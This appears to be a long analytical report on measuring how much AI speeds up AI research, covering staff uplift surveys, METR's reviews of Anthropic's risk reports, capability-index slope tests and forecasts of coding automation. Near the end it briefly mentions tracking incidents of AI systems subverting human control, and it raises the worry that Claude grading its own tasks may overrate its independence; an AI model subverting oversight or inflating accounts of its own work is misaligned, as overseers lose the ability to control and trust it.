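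The highest figures are the most recent. The Indian Express reported roughly 12x for autumn 2026, and the figure for Claude Mythos 5, a few months earlier, was 6x. OpenAI's researchers answered a question about headcount instead, and their answers imply a serial uplift of only about 1.3x.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The table converts all the percentage gains to speed-up factors. The averages for the 2024–25 poll are calculated from its five answers.

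| Survey | People | Median | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* poll, November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 1.2x | about 1.35x | about 1.31x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | 2x | 3.2x | below 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2x | 2.52x | below 2.52x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | – | – | about 4x |

A few very high answers can raise the arithmetic mean well above the median, because hardly anyone reports a factor far below 1x but there is no upper limit. In the Opus 4.5 survey, nine of the 18 people reported gains below 100%. The average across all 18 was 220%, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340%, or 4.4x. In the Opus 4.6 survey, removing one reported gain of 700% would lower the mean from 2.52x to about 2.15x.

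This also explains why the mean fell from 3.2x to 2.52x while the median stayed at 2x, even though Opus 4.6 was the better model. With samples this small, one or two enthusiasts can change the mean by more than a new model does.

The 2.52x figure for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean, while the 4x figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which is always lower unless everyone gives the same answer. One reader of Redwood Research's response compared the two and concluded that Mythos Preview raised productivity by 59% more than Opus 4.6 had. The like-for-like increase was larger, because the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 must have been below 2.52x. It is unclear whether the model caused that increase, because the two figures may come from different people answering different questions.

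Which of these averages best suits a company depends on how its employees' work fits together. Suppose one employee works 2x as fast with AI and another 8x as fast. If they work separately and used to produce equal amounts, their combined output is now 5x what it was, which is the arithmetic mean. If instead they do successive halves of the same project, the first half takes 1/2 of its old time and the second takes 1/8, so the whole project takes 5/16 as long, a speed-up of 3.2x. The geometric mean, 4x, lies between these two results, but it doesn't measure how the company's work fits together.

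### Anthropic's route from 4x to less than 2x

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided that a median answer below 3x in this kind of survey would help show that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. The median for Mythos Preview was probably above 3x, since the geometric mean of such lopsided answers tends to be close to the median. But by then the company had changed its policy, and the relevant question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

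Anthropic argued that getting more done on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. The company combined the 4x uplift with its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x. It added that doubling the pace of progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x.

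That second statement makes it possible to estimate the labour exponent Anthropic had in mind. If the exponent a is constant:

40^a = 2, so a = ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On this reading, staff who were 4x as productive made progress only 1.3x as fast. Whether "overall progress" includes gains from more training compute makes little difference. If software accounts for half of progress, the exponent for software alone would be 0.30 and the overall pace would still be about 1.26x.

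An exponent of 0.19 is low. Salaries as a share of training costs suggest 0.33, and Greenblatt's estimate is 0.55. There are several ways Anthropic could have arrived at such a small number:

- The 4x may be closer to a parallel uplift. Under the square-root rule, 4x as many people are worth a 2x serial uplift and 40x as many are worth about 6.3x, and the exponent on serial labour rises to 0.38.
- Compute may bind more tightly as labour grows, in which case no constant exponent fits. With labour and compute equally important today and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 4x labour uplift gives a multiplier of 1.6x and a 40x uplift gives only 1.95x.
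- The estimate may include diminishing returns to research, which Anthropic mentions, though they don't belong in the progress multiplier.

Anthropic's statements are therefore consistent with multipliers of both 1.3x and 1.6x, a wide range for a figure meant to be compared with a threshold of 2x.

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that coding models gave perhaps a 15% to 20% total speed-up, compared with about 5% six months earlier. That same month, the Opus 4.6 survey had a median of 2x and a mean of 2.52x. Raising these to the power of 0.19 gives 1.14x and 1.19x, or speed-ups of 14% and 19%, which are close to Amodei's range. The match suggests that people at Anthropic expect company progress to speed up much less than staff productivity. It isn't independent evidence that they are right, because Amodei may have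 been relying on the same internal estimate.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. These cases are a good reason to doubt the 4x, but they don't support a low exponent. If staff overrate the model's work, the labour uplift is smaller than they report, which is a separate correction from the one for compute.

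### Greenblatt's reply

In Redwood Research's response, Greenblatt works out what the 4x would imply if it were literally a serial uplift. With his exponent of 0.55, software progress would be about 2.15x as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75x as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold. Doubling the overall pace would take a serial uplift of about 5.3x. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x, which is still far below 40x.

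Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The last three rows show the results of his formula for these two exponents and for his best guess.

| Conversion | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statements, with a constant exponent | 1.3x | 40x |
| Greenblatt's formula, exponent 0.3 | 1.34x | 21x |
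| Greenblatt's formula, exponent 0.55 (his best guess) | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| Greenblatt's formula, exponent 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The low end of his range is close to Anthropic's estimate of what a 4x uplift does today. He and Anthropic disagree much more about how far away the threshold is, which Anthropic needs to know to anticipate reaching it.

So either the 4x is something weaker than a serial uplift, or Anthropic's conversion greatly understates what faster researchers can do. Greenblatt mostly believes the first. He guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gives a serial uplift of 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, up from about 1.3x with Opus 4.5. His formula converts the 1.55x to about 1.18x for overall progress. He also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the serial uplift closer to 1.5x than 4x.

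In a weaker sense, the 4x reported by Anthropic's staff could mean uplift on new tasks, which can be far higher than the gain in value. The medians in METR's survey (2026) were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. If Anthropic's staff answered about speed and the gap was the same for them, their 4x would mean a value uplift of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This is still well above Greenblatt's guess, so he must also think that the staff overestimated or that the gap is wider at Anthropic.

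If the 4x figure were accurate, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His forecast would change mostly because he would conclude that AI was already much closer to this milestone than he had thought, rather than because he expected faster progress from now on.

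#### What readers answered

Some readers suggested how both numbers could be right. One argued that the average of employees' speed-ups is a poor measure of an organization's speed-up. If AI quadruples the capacity of the tightest bottleneck, the next-tightest one still limits the work as a whole, so most employees could be 4x faster while the company barely speeds up. Greenblatt agreed with the principle but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap. Others pointed out that a company can move people and money to the new bottleneck, and that some apparent bottlenecks disappear because a step becomes unnecessary once another takes little effort.

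The same reader suspected that timing inflates the answers. People who have just received a new model think of the jobs that used to fill their days and now take minutes. They haven't yet noticed the slow tasks that will take up the time they saved. This bias is plausible in any survey a company conducts shortly before a release, and repeating the question a few months later would test for it.

Another reader was more sceptical, arguing that AI company staff have long described each new model as a major change and have reasons to believe it. He proposed correcting the 4x by the error in METR's first trial and suggested that the true figure was at most about 1.5x. But dividing 4 by the trial's ratio of roughly 1.5 gives 2.7x. Reaching 1.5x would require an error almost twice as large.

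A third objection was that the 4x should change a forecast less than Greenblatt claims, because the survey compares Mythos Preview with no AI at all, while forecasts already assume that researchers use AI. The 4x indeed shouldn't be treated as the effect of one model. But Greenblatt's forecast already assumed an uplift of about 1.3x with Opus 4.5, so a true total of 4x would still be a large surprise.

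Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the survey was quick and mainly captured impressions. He would also like named leaders to give their own estimates of a precisely defined uplift, and a third party to run the same survey at every company. He later welcomed the additional detail in the Opus 4.7 card.

The choice of conversion matters more as the self-reported uplifts have grown. An uplift of 12x becomes a progress speed-up of about 1.6x with a constant exponent of 0.19, but about 2.9x with Greenblatt's best guess. Even the earlier 6x becomes 2.1x with his formula. If the reported figures were true serial uplifts, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold under Greenblatt's formula but would still be well short of it under the constant exponent.

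### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on its survey of the 16 employees who had given the 30% to 700% estimates. Anthropic shared the survey questions and some other unpublished material with METR, which completed its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in April 2026.

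The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so sixteen employees choosing it can't show that the risk is very low.

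The survey's wording may also have pushed answers downwards. Its title referred to ASL-4, one of the safety levels in Anthropic's policy, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem. Any downward effect on the productivity estimates would counter the bias from enthusiastic users, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

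Five of the 16 participants initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, and METR expected the company to correct the report.

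Anthropic reasonably followed up on confusing answers, but only on those that implied a higher risk. It would not have contacted an employee who chose the lowest option through a misunderstanding. Employees may also feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling out a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations and published the first answers, though it suspected that discussing them would again have lowered the numbers.

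METR raised two deeper problems. First, people judge AI's effect on their own work badly, as METR's first trial had shown, and it is even harder to judge what a new model could do with three more months of tool-building. Second, AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers, for example if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction.

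METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report.

For future surveys, METR recommends letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%". It also wants neutral wording, a larger sample, and details of how long participants had used the model and what access they had. It suggests also tracking the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on different research inputs, neither of which depends on anyone's impressions.

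The review was not fully independent, because a nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from it and to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants to drop the general veto from future reviews.

By the time of the Mythos Preview card, the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had replaced a survey as the main evidence against full automation. The officer talked with employees, watched their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This judgment draws on far more experience than 16 survey answers, but Anthropic acknowledges that it gives outsiders even less to check.

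## Signs of acceleration in AI progress itself

Surveys, transcripts and code counts measure the work that goes into AI research. Another approach is to measure the results, because if AI speeds up AI research, companies should be improving their models faster than they used to.

Anthropic's AI progress has accelerated. In April 2026, the company found that its models' scores had recently risen 1.86x to 4.3x as fast as before, and in November METR put the speedup since October 2025 at 1.9x. But the best score from any company on Epoch AI's public index has risen at a roughly constant pace since 2024, and faster progress can have causes other than AI speeding up research.

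### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. To check for this, Anthropic first measures the overall pace of progress, whatever its cause. It reasons that AI can't be accelerating progress much if the pace hasn't risen, and that it needs to find out why if the pace has risen.

The measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on all the benchmarks, so a plain average would be unfair to models that took the harder ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from exam design that puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form:

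expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Anthropic then plots its own record-setting models by date, picks one of them as a breakpoint, and fits a straight line to each side. The slope ratio is the points gained per year after the breakpoint divided by the points gained per year before it.

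With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The higher ratio depends on two models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier with the same score, the later slope would have been about twice as steep.

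The score is also uncertain. Most benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few can measure its capability precisely. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the bend would disappear. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break from the trend at the time. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse.

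Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored close to the earlier trend line. Anthropic had fitted that line to models through Opus 4.6, and it rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the usual scatter.

One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was much larger than the Opus models, which would have given Anthropic a one-time jump while its Opus models stayed on the old path. Opus 4.7 is also a poor test of whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because Anthropic's staff had only been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, and most of the research behind Opus 4.7 was probably done before then.

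### Why Anthropic gave the credit to people

Anthropic concluded that the bend was not an AI-driven doubling. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the older, weaker models available at the time had not helped significantly. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would help competitors. It gave external reviewers more information.

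Such interviews aren't fully reliable, because a researcher who came up with an idea may not count the experiments that AI helped run as part of the discovery. But developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so there is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's researchers to underestimate it.

Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Even if AI had caused the whole bend, that would be little evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself could speed up research. The test also gives a late warning, because a model's effect shows up in the scores only once its successor is finished. The company's other arguments were that the 4x uplift its staff reported converts to much less than 4x in progress, and that AI contributions first claimed to be major had proved smaller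 on inspection.

### How close to double?

A company crosses the threshold only if AI doubles its pace of progress. Doubling the pace by hiring or buying chips would not count.

Over the next few months, Anthropic continued to report in its system cards that it was below the threshold. It reported this for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and on 1 September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was speeding up internal research in line with current trends. The 22 September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no lasting doubling of the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. That result is compatible with a short burst of doubled progress or a lasting speed-up of 1.8x.

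Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2x was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97x speedup.

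A reader of the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report could reasonably have assumed an acceleration of 1.3x. METR thought that version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

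### METR's estimate from inside the company

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure a company's acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026. The team conducted about fifteen employee interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

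One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising. The estimate based on AECI alone is 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

METR could see the acceleration partly because it had scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the results from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation and raise the estimate from the roughly 1.7x in a recent Anthropic system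 card to 1.9x.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which is evidence against bigger models alone explaining the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that AI's contribution has been growing. It also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview.

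These numbers give a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. If progress is 1.9x as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without this additional AI help progress would have been 1.18x as fast. AI has made overall progress about 1.6x as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If software normally accounts for half of progress and compute growth is unaffected, software must be improving about 2.2x as fast.

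| Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without the additional AI help | AI's effect on overall progress | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 1.9x | 1.18x | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 3x | 1.40x | 2.1x | 3.3x |

These estimates depend heavily on the 80% figure. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the middle row would give 1.3x for overall progress and a multiplier of 1.6x. However, the method also understates the multiplier compared with having no AI, because researchers were already using AI during the baseline period. If AI made software progress 1.1x as fast during that period, the multiplier would be about 2.4x instead of 2.2x.

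On the middle row, METR's findings and the Opus 5.5 card are compatible, since progress has nearly doubled but AI's contribution is less than a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and read the report but did not write it, interprets the evidence differently. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already.

The labour exponent inferred from Anthropic's April statements is about 0.19. Applied to the 12x labour uplift that staff reported in autumn 2026, it also gives 1.6x. This match is weak support for the exponent, since METR knew about the self-reports when it made its estimate. With an exponent of 0.5 on software progress, a multiplier of 2.2x would require a labour uplift of about 5x, less than half of what staff reported.

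Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

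### The public trend

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A company catching up will also improve faster than the frontier.

Epoch AI's public index shows even less change in the pace of progress. The highest score from any company's model rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score has grown by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the period. It grew by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

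The index did speed up earlier. Epoch found that it grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a slope ratio of 1.9x, the same as METR's figure for Anthropic. AI can't have caused much of that, because coding agents were only just arriving, and the researchers whom the *AI 2027* forecasters asked in late 2024 and early 2025 mostly put AI's effect on their company's progress at 1.05x to 1.3x. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. So a near-doubling can come from a new research direction that people thought of, and a slope ratio doesn't distinguish that from a speedup caused by AI.

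#### Why a modest multiplier is hard to see

Suppose the index rises 15 points a year and half of that, 7.5 points, comes from software. If AI now makes software progress 1.3x as fast, software contributes 9.75 points and the index rises 17.25 points a year. After a year, the record is 2.25 points higher than it would have been without the speedup.

Ordinary progress adds 2.25 points in 55 days, so a company could hide the whole effect by releasing its best model two months late. Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend. The scales are not identical, but a gap that size would take more than two and a half years to build up at 2.25 points a year. Companies' research compute and staff also grow during that time, and buying somewhat more chips could add two points as easily as AI could.

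A large multiplier should be visible in the index. At 2.2x, software would contribute 16.5 points, and the index would rise 24 points a year. The publicly recorded rise has been far smaller, which is decent evidence that the leading companies as a group did not have a multiplier of 2.2x throughout the past year. It is weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, because researchers built the models released by September with the help of earlier ones, and the newest internal models aren't in the public data.

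#### Why a steady trend can hide uplift

Anthropic treats an unchanged pace as a sign that AI isn't accelerating progress. This inference holds only if the pace would have stayed the same without AI, and nobody knows whether it would have.

Improvements tend to get harder to find. Suppose software progress without AI would have slowed from 7.5 points a year to 6. If AI made it 1.25x as fast, it would be back at 7.5, and the index would continue in a straight line. The true multiplier would be 1.25x, but the slope test would give 1.0x. The test can also overestimate AI's effect, because progress could speed up without any help from AI if compute for experiments grew faster than usual.

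A point may also mean something different at 160 than at 130. The scale depends on which benchmarks people happened to build, and most of their tasks have clear right answers. An AI that became much better at choosing experiments might gain few points, even though that improvement could speed up research more than another gain in coding.

Anthropic's rule still works reasonably well for a doubling, because unaided progress would have to halve at exactly the right time to hide a 2x multiplier on everything. We can learn very little from an unchanged trend about multipliers between 1x and about 1.5x.

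### How much of the research AI does

Companies have also begun to report the share of research done by AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

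Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks collected from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It arranged the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade.

Having one copy of a model check another copy's work doesn't remove the errors they share. If Claude tends to overrate how independently it works, both copies probably will. Anthropic could ask staff to grade a few hundred of the tasks and see how far their grades differ from Claude's.

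The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests, because the number of tasks that pass a cut-off can rise quickly while the average moves slowly. If AI was already doing half the work on many tasks in February and does two thirds of it now, many of those tasks could have crossed the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in a few months.

#### A share is not a speed

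In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is a good indication of how much work people delegate to Claude, but not of how much time they save.

Suppose a research team has a fixed workload, AI takes over 26% of it, and nobody spends any time supervising. The team still has to do the other 74%, so its speed-up is

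1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35x

With a labour exponent of 0.5, this converts to a progress multiplier of 1.16x. In practice a person supervises every AL4 task, so the saving on those tasks is smaller. If checking an agent's work takes as long as doing the task would have, there is no saving.

The 1.35x limit applies only to the speed-up from AI-led tasks, and AI also helps with most of the other work. If the 64% of work where AI collaborates goes 1.5x as fast, and AI doesn't help with the remaining 10%, the team needs 0.64 ÷ 1.5 + 0.10, or about 53% of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.9x. If collaboration saves no time, the speed-up stays at 1.35x, even though the index value is the same.

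The workload isn't fixed either. The tasks come from work that Anthropic's staff did with AI's help in July 2026, so every Cadillac task they hand to an agent raises the share of tasks that AI leads without speeding up anything else.

OpenAI's measures have similar limits. In its *Research acceleration* post of September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition describes what the system can do, so a system could meet it whether such tasks made up 5% or 50% of OpenAI's research.

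The post's figure of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time per human workday is closer to a quantity of labour, though nothing in the post supports counting an hour of agent time as equal to an hour of a researcher's. If they were equal, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour. That parallel uplift would equal a serial uplift of about 2x under the square-root rule and a progress multiplier of about 1.4x.

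#### A sceptical reading

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, doubts that these figures show an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were already making AI much better at research, we would expect each new model to do clearly better on such tasks.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who equates more agent work with more progress, but less of a challenge to the claim that AI speeds up researchers modestly. A flat score shows that a new model working alone solves about as many of these tasks as the last one did. People could still be getting faster because they are running more agents or have learned which tasks to hand over. And if the tasks are all very hard, a model could improve a lot at everyday research work before solving any more of them.

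Naam had earlier converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump than Anthropic had. He used a Claude model for this, and at least one older score in his graph doesn't match the published value, so the result needs checking. But his general caution about Anthropic's index is reasonable, because METR's estimate also shrinks when it includes other companies' models.

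### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even a real AI-driven acceleration could fade if each round of better software adds less than the one before. The quantities in Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 analysis allow a rough check.

Let r, the return to research, be the number of times software doubles when research input doubles once, and let α be the labour exponent. Suppose AI does all the research labour, a doubling of software doubles that labour, and the number of chips stays fixed. Then one doubling of software leads to another α × r doublings, which lead to more in turn. These successive gains shrink towards zero if α × r is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

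With Cunningham and colleagues' r = 1 and α = 0.5, one initial doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. With α = 0.33, based on salaries as a share of training costs, the total is one and a half. In both cases, AI adds to progress but doesn't cause runaway growth.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Multiplying the highest r cited earlier for a subfield of AI research (1.9) by Greenblatt's α of 0.55 gives about 1.05, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, α will fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, and the loop will fade sooner. The supply of chips can also grow, which could keep progress accelerating even when software alone couldn't.

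METR, which had access to the data, saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks big enough to stop progress from speeding up further. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. METR's finding also concerns the near future, when AI still does only part of the work, while the calculation above concerns a time when AI does all of it.

### What companies could report

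Chan and colleagues proposed measures in March 2026 that would fill some of these gaps. One is the share of a company's research budget spent on compute and other capital rather than on staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing research labour, and accountants can measure it without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. But it would also rise if chips became a better investment for other reasons, or if a company bought more chips to serve customers and counted some of them as research.

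Another measure is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether the hours saved on coding go into choosing experiments or supervising agents. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track the effects on oversight, including incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. They worry that automation might speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

According to Anthropic's September figures, about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D during one week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The company cautions that these shares understate the effort put into safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. It plans to publish such figures regularly. If it keeps the task list and the grading model the same each time, outsiders will at least be able to see how fast delegation to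 AI is growing. A second index, built on a list of tasks from before AI, would show how much of that growth is in work people used to do by hand.

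## How forecasters turn the measurements into model inputs

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 assumed a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 5 in March 2027, when its superhuman coder arrives. In the scenario, the part that AI adds (the multiplier minus 1) doubles about every six months during 2026, then doubles again in two months.

### A lower starting point

The AI Futures Project now thinks the early-2025 uplift estimate in *AI 2027* was too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the early-2025 estimate was too high because METR's slowdown trial hadn't come out when they wrote *AI 2027*.

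The revision affected the forecasters' score for uplift, which was 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their old, unrevised estimate for April 2025. They were replying to the newsletter Second Thoughts, which had first taken the score to mean that uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x by February 2026, and the revised estimate is that it rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Uplift rose by 0.05 from the old starting point of 1.2x, which is 17% of the predicted rise of 0.30. It rose by 0.20 from the new starting point of 1.05x, which is two thirds of the predicted rise. Kokotajlo describes the real case as a line with a similar slope that has shifted down.

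Assuming a smaller speed-up from AI delays the forecast. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

That model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. But nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its software engineers, and people disagree about whether the trend will steepen. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa notes that the parameter for this steepening could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

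In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It gives coding uplift the most weight. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the present uplift and d is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. If U is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone, then

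months until the milestone = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimate of the present uplift is 2x. He treats 1.04x as a rough lower bound, because METR's late-2025 trial found speed-ups of 1.04x to about 1.2x and probably missed the people who gain most. On the high side, he considers the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. He also uses a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI makes all AI research labour 1.7x as productive, and presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

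His median doubling time for uplift minus one is five months. He starts from two Anthropic surveys, one with a median uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and one with a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between the two surveys, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months.

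But Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index, so the forecasters replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthens the interval from seven months to about a year, and the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

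The third input is an uplift of 20x at the milestone. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in its median case. The forecasters expect the true value to be a little lower, because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

### How long from 2x to 20x

When uplift rises from 2x to 20x, uplift minus one rises from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in about 21 months, or around May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs, keeping the milestone at 20x.

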